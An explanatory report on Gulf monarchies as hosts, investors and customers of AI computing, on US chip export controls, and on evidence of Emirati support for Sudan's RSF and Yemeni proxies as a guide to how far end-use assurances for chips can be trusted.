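# Gulf states as hosts and financiers of AI computing power, and what their conduct abroad implies for governance

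## The Gulf monarchies, AI chips and US export controls

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are hereditary monarchies on the Persian Gulf whose economies depend largely on oil and gas. In recent years their governments have invested heavily in artificial intelligence (AI), building data centres at home and buying shares in AI developers through sovereign funds (state-owned investment funds). Both activities centre on computing power, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the buildings and electricity those chips need. American companies design the leading chips, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have them.

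The same governments have armed and paid forces in other countries' wars, often through proxies, meaning armed groups, companies or individuals that let a state act abroad and deny its role. Anyone deciding whether to put advanced chips in the Gulf therefore has to judge how well, if at all, a government's handling of weapons and money predicts its handling of computing power.

### Rule by family

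The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. Abu Dhabi holds most of the oil, and its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president of the federation. In Saudi Arabia the Al Saud family reigns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman heads the government. An emir from the Al Thani family rules Qatar. In all three countries, the ruler appoints senior officials, many of them relatives, and no elected parliament can dismiss him.

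Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE president, holds senior roles in both government and the AI industry. He is the country's national security adviser, chairs the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, which includes Core42 (cloud services) and Khazna (data centres), and heads MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS written by researchers who toured the UAE in late 2024, describes him as the head of a sovereign wealth empire of reportedly $1.5 trillion.

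In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon holds several of the posts that could block a foreign government's quiet request for computing time or a look at a customer's data. In many countries, a security chief who wanted to grant such a request would have to persuade a company's board, and perhaps a regulator and a fund with its own trustees, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist. Sheikh Tahnoon's positions show that he could order such a favour, but they are not evidence that he has. The arrangement is also useful to Washington, because a promise from him commits the security establishment, the money and the data centres together.

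Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement. Its Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns Humain, the national AI company it set up in 2025, and the crown prince chairs the company (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). He also chairs the PIF. In Qatar, the emir appoints the board of the sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority.

### What the developers want and what the rulers want

The Gulf's main attraction for AI developers is electricity. The US Department of Energy estimates that data centres could use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, and slow permits and a crowded grid already delay new sites there. The UAE has spare electricity. The consultancy PwC, cited by CSIS, forecasts that the country will have 26.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2030 and use 21.2 gigawatts domestically. A tenth of that surplus would run about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard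 AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The 5-gigawatt campus that Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025 would use nearly all of it.

Construction in the Gulf is also fast. Khazna planned to finish a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman within 15 to 18 months. Emirati officials like to cite their four nuclear reactors at Barakah, which took just under 12 years from groundbreaking to the last grid connection, while the two newest American reactors took 14. The claim that Gulf construction is also much cheaper seems weaker. The reported price of the Ajman centre, $272 million, comes to about $2.7 million per megawatt, but Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt for a group of new centres. American builders pay $10 million to $11 million per megawatt.

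The Gulf states also supply money. MGX was one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate, the $500 billion plan to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations column, lists accommodating regulation as another Gulf advantage. Harithas (2025) had already warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that developers drift towards cheap power and generous incentives, in places that may not be reliably on Washington's side or out of Beijing's reach.

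The rulers need a source of income after oil. Emirati strategists told the CSIS researchers that they want AI to supply 20 percent of the country's non-oil economy by 2031. Some leaders seem to expect far more. According to one foreign official, Sheikh Tahnoon believes that AI will soon be able to do any job a human can, though he has said nothing like this in public.

Standing also matters, because a small state that both Washington and Beijing court can extract better terms from each. Omran Sharaf, an assistant minister for science and technology, has said openly that the countries that best steer between the two powers benefit most. Officials are less open about protection, but a country that houses hundreds of thousands of American-owned chips gives the United States one more reason to defend it.

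### Host, financier, customer

A Gulf government can hold power over AI by hosting a data centre, investing in an AI company, or buying chips and computing time. These roles give quite different kinds of control, but they are often conflated in arguments about the Gulf.

The host state is the one where the data centre stands and whose law and police have authority over it. It can cut the electricity, send inspectors into the building, demand priority for its own ministries when capacity runs short, or seize the machines. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* lists an attempt to seize the chips among the Gulf states' options if AI comes to seem too important to leave to foreigners, and Chavez warns that a host's sovereignty over the hardware may eventually override American influence, whatever the contracts intended. Seizure is the crudest of these powers and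 perhaps the least useful, because the host could expect no replacements or support from the American suppliers. Inspection could be worth more, because inspectors might copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and so obtain the model itself. Encryption and guarded rooms make this harder, but an intruder backed by the host's police starts from a better position than a hacker abroad.

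A financier gets votes and information. Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42 gives an idea of what a minority stake buys, although the money went from America to the Gulf. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and received a seat on G42's board. A director sees plans and accounts before the public does, but cannot switch off a data centre or read a model's weights, and the other owners can outvote a small shareholder on anything they care about. The prospect of further funding gives a financier softer influence. Chavez argues that American firms might take positions on governance or human rights that they would not otherwise take, in order to keep Gulf money coming, and that the same money could sway US export decisions.

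A government that rents computing time or pays for a model can use it on hospital records or to surveil dissidents, within whatever limits the seller writes into the contract and manages to enforce. Its leverage over the seller is that of any large client who might leave. A customer that buys chips and runs them itself is also the host. Humain's agreement with Nvidia starts with 18,000 advanced chips that Humain will own and operate, so no American company will run the machines. In Microsoft's arrangement with G42, by contrast, G42 owns the building and Microsoft runs the cloud inside it.

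Abu Dhabi hosts AI computing, invests in it and buys it. G42 pays for and owns the new campus, MGX invests in American AI projects, and the Emirati state buys cloud services. A developer in a dispute with Abu Dhabi could therefore be opposed by its landlord, its shareholder and its client at the same time.

### How the United States controls chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is its permission, usually case by case, to send a controlled item to a named recipient abroad. An exporter with a shipment of AI chips works through roughly these steps:

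1. Check whether the item is on the control list. Advanced AI chips carry the code 3A090 and computers that contain them 4A090. Factories outside the United States, mostly in Taiwan, make these chips, but American law still applies to them if the makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, sets out that test.
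2. Check the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the group largely settles whether the exporter needs a licence. The duty also covers anyone who later sends the chips on to another country or passes them to a new owner in the same one.
3. Check who will receive the chips. Since November 2023 a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence wherever it is, so a Chinese subsidiary in Dubai counts as Chinese.
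4. Look for a licence exception, which permits certain shipments without an application. If none fits, apply. BIS can attach conditions to its approval, among them end-use assurances: the recipient's promises about who will use the chips, where and for what.

Country Group A contains close US partners, and Group D contains countries that worry Washington. Group D has a numbered column for each concern, including D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for states under a US arms embargo, such as China. A listing bans nothing by itself, but other provisions refer to the lists, so an old listing can have new effects. The UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026, according to BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Its AI companies needed chip licences because of a list about missiles.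 One Emirati official complained to the CSIS researchers of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".

For years the export controls covered the movement of chips much better than their use. Remote access lets a customer use chips over a network without having them shipped. Diversion, which means giving a controlled item or the use of it to someone who is not allowed to have it, can happen through either shipment or remote access.

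### The Gulf under the rules, 2023 to 2026

BIS began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later it extended the licence requirement to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, along with the rest of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 apart from a few close partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, wrote that the purpose was to stop firms from countries of concern getting the chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Another firm, Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, wrote of countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China. The Gulf states therefore came under chip controls as possible routes for diversion to China, not because anyone was accusing them of planning to misuse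 the chips themselves.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration replaced this patchwork with a worldwide three-tier scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips without restriction. China and other states under a US arms embargo remained under what Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* calls an effective ban. The other 150 or so countries, including all three Gulf states, went into the middle tier, where access depended on the quantity of chips and on security. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the terms.

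| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 advanced chips, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
| Companies without approved status, taken together | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the government signed a technology-security arrangement with Washington |
| An approved company from the middle tier | 320,000 chips over two years |
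| An approved company from the top tier | Up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity |

BIS set the allowances by computing performance rather than number of chips, so newer, faster chips would have used them up sooner. In the AGORA text, the small-order allowance is 26.9 million units a year of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 1,700 H100s, at roughly 15,800 units each.

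The caps were less absolute than Gulf officials feared. Chips for approved operators did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. But to win approval, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and satisfy BIS about its ownership, staff and suppliers. A company like G42 could have grown large under the rule, but only by accepting that scrutiny. The rule also restricted renting chips to outsiders to train the most powerful models, and it put the weights of closed models under export control for the first time.

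Supporters of the caps wanted to stop Chinese and Russian firms from renting access in the Gulf to AI chips they could not buy. Critics, including AI developers and cloud companies, argued that the caps would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers and cut off foreign capital. Brookings' *The New AI Diffusion Export Control Rule Will Undermine US AI Leadership* also argued against the rule.

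On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule and during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justified the decision on the grounds that the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by relegating them to "second-tier status". Under deals from the tour, the UAE would reportedly buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. G42's share for a single year would have matched the higher of the rule's two country caps.

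BIS had done less than its announcement suggested. It told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule but left the text in the regulations, and the licence requirements from 2023 stayed in force throughout, as Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' briefings, explained in 2026. As before January 2025, Gulf buyers needed American permission but faced no country cap. Data-centre operators could still seek advance approval under a 2024 BIS programme that imposed audits and reporting duties, but according to Chavez, no Gulf company appeared to have obtained it as of October 2025. The number of chips a country got, and the terms, became open to negotiation.

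The US Commerce Department did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). A rule in force since 19 November restores the licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also partly closes the rental gap by requiring exporters to obtain a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed state. Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain subject to licensing, while the UAE has had a separate, looser status since July 2026.

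### What past conduct can tell

Buyers of arms and buyers of chips make much the same promise, that the goods will stay with the named user and serve the stated purpose. The UAE's accusers say that weapons sent there have turned up in Sudan, which Abu Dhabi denies. If true, this would seem relevant to the UAE's promises about chips, but the connection needs to be explained, because one part of a government can follow the rules while another breaks them.

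If the people who approved an arms transfer also run the data centres, they probably treat signed assurances the same way in both roles. This inference depends on who holds which offices. It is stronger for Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon's posts span security and AI, than it would be for a state with separate ministries and independent boards.

The comparison between arms and chips is weaker on incentives. A state that arms a proxy advances its own aims in a war it cares about, whereas providing a Chinese company with computing power would mainly serve China and reward the host indirectly, through trade, goodwill and continued ties with an alternative supplier. Those rewards still matter, since China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by the Emirati government's estimate. Even so, a government could be reckless in Sudan and careful with Nvidia's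 chips without being inconsistent. Its record in foreign wars may be a better guide to how it would use computing power for its own purposes, such as surveillance or supplying an ally.

The remaining mechanism is weak punishment. Rulers who broke assurances about weapons and faced few consequences from Washington may expect the same if they break assurances about chips.

The main objection to this argument is that the Gulf states are rich, want American chips badly, and would be foolish to risk losing them. "We cannot work with both sides," G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in 2023. The supply of chips in 2025 supported this objection, because only the United States could offer half a million a year. Just Security put Chinese production of Huawei's main AI chips at about 200,000 in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, probably less than China itself needed. The first announced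 deployment abroad, in Malaysia, was for 3,000 chips.

Suppose a ruler gains *G* by letting a forbidden user in, loses *L* if Washington cuts him off, and puts the chance that Washington both finds out and acts at *p*. If he weighs only these gains and losses, he cheats when *G* > *p* × *L*. The two sides focus on different terms: the objection is about *L*, which is very large, while past conduct bears mostly on *p*. If he thinks the penalty will never be imposed, its size will not deter him.

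There are reasons to put *p* higher for chips than for guns. A data centre stays where it is, auditors can count the machines in it, and American companies operate many of the Gulf sites. Rented computing time is harder to trace because nothing physical is shipped. *p* also depends on whether the United States punishes the violations it detects. Chavez notes that revoking licences is expensive and politically difficult, and that it comes after the damage is done. Every American firm with a campus in Abu Dhabi or a Gulf fund among its shareholders would have reason to lobby against it.

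*L* is not fixed either. Chips already in place keep working after a licence ends, so a host with a full data centre has less to lose than one still waiting for deliveries. *L* also shrinks if China catches up in AI. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology because they believed America was ahead. They had chosen Chinese firms for their 5G mobile networks, where they saw no such American lead.

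## Sudan: the UAE and the Rapid Support Forces

In December 2024 the UAE assured the White House that it would not send weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, and two members of Congress stopped trying to block an arms sale because of that promise. The promise closely resembles an end-use assurance for chips. Judging whether the UAE kept it requires evidence about the country's role in Sudan, some of which is very good and some of which is thin.

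### The war

Sudan's war began in April 2023, after the leaders of the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force, fell out over plans to merge the two during a failed transition to civilian rule. General Abdel-Fattah Burhan commands the army, and General Mohammed Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commands the RSF. The RSF grew out of the janjaweed, militias notorious for atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, in the early 2000s. In January 2025 the US government determined that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur, which the RSF denies.

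From May 2024 the RSF besieged El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, and starved its people. When it took the city in late October 2025, its fighters killed, raped and robbed civilians on a large scale, including people trying to flee. The UN Human Rights Council's Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan concluded that the events bore "the hallmarks of genocide".

A year later the RSF was losing ground. By late November 2026 senior commanders were changing sides almost every week and taking hundreds of fighters with them, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026). The army had retaken the capital, Khartoum, in 2025 and was advancing towards Darfur, though the RSF was still gaining territory near the Ethiopian border. The same report put the dead at nearly 60,000, and other estimates reach hundreds of thousands. About 13 million people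 have fled their homes.

Both sides depend on foreign suppliers. Egypt and Saudi Arabia back the army, and Turkey and Iran have reportedly helped to arm it, according to *U.S., U.K. Won't Stop UAE's Support to Sudan's RSF*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Just Security. Imported drones let both forces strike far beyond the front lines (Daily Maverick, 2026). RSF strikes on the town of Kalogi in December 2025, the first of which hit a kindergarten, killed 114 people. An army strike on a hospital in Ed Daein in March 2026 killed 70. The UN mission has only begun to investigate the army's suppliers, so there may be more evidence about the UAE partly because investigators started looking into it earlier.

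### Flights into Darfur

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a network in the UAE, Chad, south-eastern Libya and the Somali region of Puntland supplied the RSF with weapons, drones and personnel. Its chair, Mohamed Chande Othman, presented the finding to the Human Rights Council in September 2026 (UNOG Newsroom, *HRC63*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Othman also referred to "individuals and entities" in the UAE, a phrase that does not directly accuse the government.

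A separate body, the UN Panel of Experts on the Sudan, monitors the arms embargo that the Security Council imposed on Darfur in 2004. By late 2024 the panel had called the accusation that the UAE was sending the RSF weapons through Chad "credible", according to AFP's *UAE says will not arm Sudan paramilitary RSF* (2024). In July 2026 Reuters journalists saw a draft of a newer panel report, which contained much more information about the aircraft involved.

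Three ageing Boeing 727s began appearing at the airport in N'Djamena, Chad's capital, in November 2024. The panel could find no logged flights by any of them since then, and suspected the operators of trying to avoid detection. It concluded that the planes had carried fighters, mercenaries, drones and weapons for the RSF, citing communications from two governments and two eyewitnesses in Nyala, the RSF's main base in Darfur. Reuters had separately tracked the planes from Chad to RSF hubs using satellite images and phone data (Lewis, Levinson and Dziadosz, 2026, *Boeings identified in Reuters report carried weapons for Sudanese paramilitary*).

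That is fairly strong evidence that the flights took place, decent evidence of what they carried, and much weaker evidence that they were connected to Abu Dhabi. Reuters linked the planes to companies owned by an American military contractor, found no sign that any authority had accused him of wrongdoing, and quoted a business partner who denied any connection with the RSF.

The evidence on the Libyan route has a similar gap. Researchers at the Conflict Insights Group, a security organisation, counted 143 landings by Ilyushin Il-76 cargo planes at Kufra, in south-east Libya, between April and December 2025. The news site allAfrica says the pattern mirrors older Emirati arms routes. Newsday reports that UN experts on Libya found that a local battalion at Kufra passed recruits, weapons and fuel to the RSF. But satellite images cannot show what the planes carried, and a resemblance to older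 routes is fairly weak evidence of who sent it.

### A Chinese howitzer, and how far investigators traced it

Weapons found in Sudan are better evidence, because their manufacturers sold them to known buyers. The UN mission reported that equipment in RSF-held areas matched systems that other countries had exported to the UAE. According to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026), this equipment included FK-2000 air-defence systems, radars, armoured vehicles and the AH-4, a 155-millimetre howitzer made by the Chinese company NORINCO.

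A government that exports a howitzer usually asks the buyer for an end-user certificate, which names the final user and promises that the gun will go nowhere else without the seller's consent. When such a gun turns up in a war zone, investigators can establish a breach in four steps:

1. Identify the model from the weapon itself or from photographs.
2. Find out which countries bought that model.
3. Take the serial number to the manufacturer, whose records give the buyer of that particular gun.
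4. Ask the exporting government what the buyer promised and whether it ever approved a transfer.

For the AH-4, the findings reported by Sudan Tribune reach only the second step. The UAE bought this type of howitzer, and some are in territory the RSF holds. How far this incriminates the UAE depends on how many other customers NORINCO had for the howitzer, and whether any of them had a reason and a route to supply Darfur. The match looks more damaging alongside the air-defence systems and radars, because a different supplier would have needed to own much the same collection of equipment as the Emirati army.

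The last two steps need China's help. Sudan Tribune does not report a serial number, an end-use promise to Beijing or a Chinese penalty, so the howitzer is evidence of a transfer but only suggests that such a promise was broken. If the UAE did send it to Darfur, it violated the UN embargo, whatever the sales contract said. The mission asked states to enforce that embargo and to hold suppliers and brokers legally accountable.

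Ammunition is even harder to trace than a howitzer, which can sit in a captured depot for years with its markings intact. A shell breaks into fragments when it explodes, so investigators usually need an unfired round or a labelled crate to identify the shipment.

### Gold and companies in the UAE

The RSF pays for much of its war with gold. UN experts found that it has long used its control of gold mines to fund operations. Dubai is one of the world's main gold markets, and the United States has imposed sanctions on UAE companies controlled by RSF leaders.

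This is good evidence that the RSF does business in the UAE, but weaker evidence of government policy. Dubai attracts traders and shell companies of many kinds, and a state can tolerate a militia's businesses without arming its fighters. The money matters more as a possible motive. Cameron Hudson, a former US official who works on the region, told the Associated Press that the UAE wanted to defeat Islamists in the Sudanese state and to acquire its most productive assets. The UAE denies this.

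### The Colombian fighters

The most detailed evidence concerns former Colombian soldiers. *From Bogotá to El Fasher*, a Human Rights Watch report (Shea, 2026), sets out how an Abu Dhabi company, Global Security Services Group (GSSG), appears to have hired hundreds of them since 2024, who then fought alongside the RSF. A recruitment agency in Colombia found the men, who signed contracts with GSSG and passed through Emirati state facilities at Ghiyathi and Al Wathba. They then travelled to Sudan through Somalia, Libya or Chad. One told Shea that his handlers took him out of Abu Dhabi "clandestinely, through the back of the airport", according to an article that allAfrica republished in June 2026. His plane stopped briefly in eastern Chad and went on to Nyala.

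The fighters, known as the Desert Wolves, opened a base in Nyala in March 2025. The UN panel found that they flew drones and took part in planning during the siege of El Fasher. A survivor of the killings there described white men in helmets and fatigues, carrying sniper rifles, who stood beside the RSF fighters as they shot people. Shea thinks the men were most likely Colombians. Other contractors trained recruits, and one said that many of his were "young children".

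The Colombian news outlet La Silla Vacía counted about 300 Colombians, while the UN panel considered estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 credible.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. Human Rights Watch drew on interviews, contracts, company records and geolocated video. The New Arab's *UAE-backed Colombian mercenaries gave key support to RSF in El Fasher seizure* (2026) reports that the Conflict Insights Group used location data from more than 50 of the fighters' phones to track them to military sites with Emirati links and then to Sudan. Witnesses described to the UN mission two months of training at Ghiyathi alongside RSF fighters.

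Whether the Emirati state or a private company ran the operation remains contested. GSSG's founder, Ahmed Mohammed al-Humairi, is a senior official in the UAE's Presidential Court, and the company has provided security for government ministries. Human Rights Watch reasoned in *Sudan* (2026) that a highly centralised state must know who is training on its own military bases, and noted that Emirati law requires private security companies to coordinate with the authorities. Both points make it hard to believe that the state was unaware of the operation, but they do not establish that it directed it.

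A Human Rights Watch statement of 7 December 2026, republished as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), also addressed whether the UAE directed the fighters. Human Rights Watch had interviewed 11 former RSF officers and seven Colombian fighters. Six of the former officers and four of the Colombians described military training in the UAE by people who seemed to be Emirati officers. Three from each group said that Emirati authorities had sent instructions to the Colombians and to RSF commanders through an encrypted chat app. Two of the Colombians identified another training base, at Hatta near the border with Oman, with the insignia of the UAE's Presidential Guard on its walls.

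Ten of the 11 officers had defected to the Sudanese army, which controls their amnesty and has a strong interest in blaming the UAE. The Colombians have no tie to the army, and their agreement with the defectors makes the account considerably more believable. But the claim about instructions depends on what witnesses believed about the people they were in contact with by chat. Human Rights Watch wrote to the UAE on 3 December and had received no reply when it published four days later, though that left little time to answer.

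### The denials and the court case

The UAE denies giving the RSF military, logistical, financial or political support. It says that it complies with UN sanctions and sends only humanitarian aid, and it responded to the mission's report by calling for a ceasefire and stronger sanctions (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*). A spokesperson for the UAE's mission to the UN told Reuters that the authorities had investigated GSSG and found that it "is not involved in any mercenary activity in Sudan". An investigation by the accused state is weak evidence, and its finding is hard to reconcile with the contracts and the phone data.

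The UAE cooperated with the fact-finding mission (Africanews, 2026), which neither the Sudanese army nor the RSF had done. But it did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions before the May report.

Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice in 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the UAE had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that keeps such disputes out of the court. The judges did not rule on whether the UAE had armed the RSF.

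Security Council members received the UN panel's report in July, but it was still unpublished in November. Bahrain had objected to its release, reportedly at the UAE's request, according to a *New York Times* account summarised in allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). The UAE denied trying to influence Bahrain. By then UN investigators had sent the council another confidential report, which identified GSSG as the main recruiter of the Colombians.

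### The assurance of December 2024

In late 2024 the Biden administration wanted to sell the UAE $1.2 billion worth of advanced rockets and long-range missiles. Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, were trying to block the sale in Congress over Sudan. On 19 December Van Hollen released a letter from Brett McGurk, the White House coordinator for the Middle East. McGurk wrote that the UAE had told the administration that it was "not now transferring any weapons to the RSF" and would not do so in future. He acknowledged that the administration had received reports to the contrary. Van Hollen and Jacobs dropped their attempt to block the sale.

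As part of the bargain, McGurk promised an assessment by 17 January 2025 of whether the assurance was credible and reliable. Van Hollen said he would try to block arms sales again if the UAE did not comply. Within weeks, a US intelligence briefing had cast doubt on the assurance, according to Just Security.

The briefing is the most direct evidence that the UAE broke its promise, and the public cannot examine it. The other evidence does not show a breach of the promise's wording as clearly as the UAE's critics sometimes imply. The howitzers in RSF territory could have arrived before December 2024. The Boeings reportedly carried weapons after that date, but their link to the UAE is weak. The strongest later evidence concerns training and hired soldiers, but the sentence McGurk quoted covers only the transfer of weapons, so the UAE could comply with it even while a company in Abu Dhabi supplied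 the RSF with a battalion.

The timing was also poor. The lawmakers gave up their leverage over this sale when they let it go ahead, and the assessment was due three days before the administration that had promised it left office. The incoming president, Donald Trump, had been more willing to sell weapons to the UAE. He announced the Gulf chip deals in May 2025, less than five months after the assurance.

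### Who paid a price

Governments have sanctioned people and companies involved in the Emirati operation, but not the Emiratis themselves. The United States and Britain sanctioned Colombian recruiters and companies and a firm in Panama. In April 2026 a Security Council committee added Álvaro Andrés Quijano Becerra, a retired Colombian colonel living in Abu Dhabi, and his wife to its sanctions list for running the recruitment. As of June 2026, none of these sanctions covered GSSG or Mohamed Hamdan Alzaabi, the Emirati businessman who appears to own it.

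Washington has treated Rwanda more harshly than the UAE. In March 2026 the Trump administration sanctioned Rwanda's entire military for covertly supporting a militia in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Just Security argues that both Biden's and Trump's officials considered the UAE too powerful, and too useful on other matters, for comparable treatment. That is an opinion, but it is hard to find another explanation for the difference. Some pressure has come from Congress, where Jim McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, urged the National Basketball Association to reconsider its partnership with the UAE.

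Britain has been similarly cautious. Emirati officials reportedly cancelled meetings with British counterparts in 2024 because a British diplomat had not defended the UAE against Sudan's accusations at the Security Council. By October 2026 Britain was calling for the publication of the panel's report. Amjad Farid, an adviser to Sudan's army-led government, replied that Britain was also licensing more military exports to the UAE. He said licences in the category covering aircraft and drones were worth £4 million in 2023, £87 million in 2024 and £77 million in 2025. Farid speaks for a party to the war, and his figures come from a Sudanese state news agency dispatch republished by allAfrica. Licence values also do not show that any British equipment reached Sudan. But if the figures are right, the accusations did not stop British licensing from growing.

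### From howitzers to server racks

The previous section used *p* for the chance that Washington both detects a violation and acts on it. In Sudan, UN experts, journalists and apparently American intelligence officers detected a great deal, but the UAE itself faced almost no penalties. An Emirati official who applied this experience to chips would probably conclude that the UAE could withstand being caught in a violation.

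He might be wrong, because the US government cares more about China's access to AI chips than about Sudan. Rwanda's case also shows that US tolerance varies by country and over time. Still, Just Security attributes US leniency to the UAE's power and its importance to other American interests, and both reasons would also apply in a dispute over chips.

Chips, however, are easier to track physically than weapons. Shells explode and a howitzer can be moved across a desert at night, but an auditor can return to a data centre every six months and check serial numbers against the supplier's records. Any missing machine would need an explanation, whereas the UN's investigators had to wait for weapons to appear in a war zone and then trace where they came from.

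Counting the machines in a data centre would not reveal who was using them. Remote access is more like the training at Ghiyathi than the howitzer, because the UAE's accusers say outsiders were trained there, on Emirati soil. No controlled object had to cross a border, and an inspector counting the rifles on the base would have found none missing. Human Rights Watch and the Conflict Insights Group uncovered the training through contracts, phone records and participants willing to talk. The equivalents for a data centre would be customer contracts, usage logs and staff who can report what they see without fear of arrest.

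Investigators also took a long time. GSSG was apparently hiring Colombians in 2024, and Human Rights Watch published its full account in May 2026. A developer renting computing power can train a large AI model in a few months and copy the weights abroad in far less time, so an investigation at that pace would end long after the developer had the trained model.

The December 2024 promise also shows why the wording of assurances matters. An assurance that the UAE will not "transfer" chips would leave the same kind of gap as one about weapons, because a Chinese company could rent the chips without moving them. A private Emirati firm could sign the rental contract, just as GSSG signed the Colombians' contracts, and the government could then say it had transferred nothing.

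## Yemen and Libya: Gulf-backed forces and the break between Riyadh and Abu Dhabi

Saudi Arabia and the UAE went to war in Yemen as allies in March 2015. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed an Emirati shipment there. By then both governments had deals for American chips, so the quarrel matters to anyone who treats "the Gulf" as one partner in AI. In Libya the UAE and Qatar backed opposing sides, and a UN arms embargo did not restrain either of them.

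### Two patrons in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement from northern Yemen with Iranian support, seized the capital, Sanaa, in September 2014. Saudi Arabia and the UAE led a coalition to restore the internationally recognised government. The UN Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, more than half of them from causes such as hunger and disease.

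The allies soon backed different Yemeni factions, as Al-Dawsari (2026) recounts in *From coalition to confrontation*. Saudi Arabia supported the government, relied on air power and guarded its own border. The UAE distrusted that government because Islah had influence in it, and the UAE associated the party with the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement it lists as a terrorist organization. It instead recruited in the south, which was a separate state until 1990 and where many people want independence again. It trained and equipped forces such as the Giants Brigades, and backed the Southern Transitional Council (STC), a separatist body formed in 2017. Emirati officials claimed to have trained 200,000 Yemeni fighters.

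In 2019 the UAE withdrew most of its own forces from Yemen. The Yemen analyst Mohammed al-Basha told Middle East Eye that the tanks, Patriot air defences and Apache helicopters left then, and that only advisers and intelligence and counterterrorism staff remained. The southern forces, which were outside the government's chain of command, stayed and gradually pushed the government out of the south. None of this was secret in the way the Sudan operation was, but the UAE denied directing particular attacks.

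Saudi Arabia tried to contain the split by brokering a deal in 2019 that gave the north and south equal shares of the cabinet and required all armed forces to come under the government's ministries. The new cabinet took office, but the forces never merged. In April 2022 Riyadh pressed the president to hand power to an eight-member Presidential Leadership Council, half of whose members had Emirati backing. It then sponsored about 75,000 fighters who formally served the council's president but took their orders from Riyadh, bypassing the government Saudi Arabia had intervened to restore.

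### The break

In early December 2025 the STC seized Hadramawt, an oil-rich province with a 700-kilometre border with Saudi Arabia. It also gained control of neighbouring al-Mahra, through which Riyadh had long wanted to build an oil pipeline to the Indian Ocean. Some observers saw the advance as Emirati retaliation over Sudan. Two weeks earlier, the Saudi crown prince had urged President Trump to push for peace in Sudan and suggested more sanctions on the RSF. The timing lends some support to this view, but the STC also had its own motive, because talks with the Houthis were resuming and more territory would strengthen its bargaining position.

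On 26 December the STC refused to withdraw. That same day the Emirati foreign ministry, in *UAE Welcomes Saudi Arabia’s Efforts to Support Security and Stability in Yemen* (2025), praised the kingdom's "constructive role". Over the next two days, two ships from the Emirati port of Fujairah arrived at Mukalla, in Hadramawt. The coalition's Saudi spokesman, Turki al-Maliki, said the ships had no permits, FDD's Long War Journal (2025) reported. He also said their crews had disabled tracking systems and unloaded weapons and combat vehicles for the STC. Saudi aircraft struck the port on 30 December. Riyadh called the Emirati actions "extremely dangerous", AP (2025) reported.

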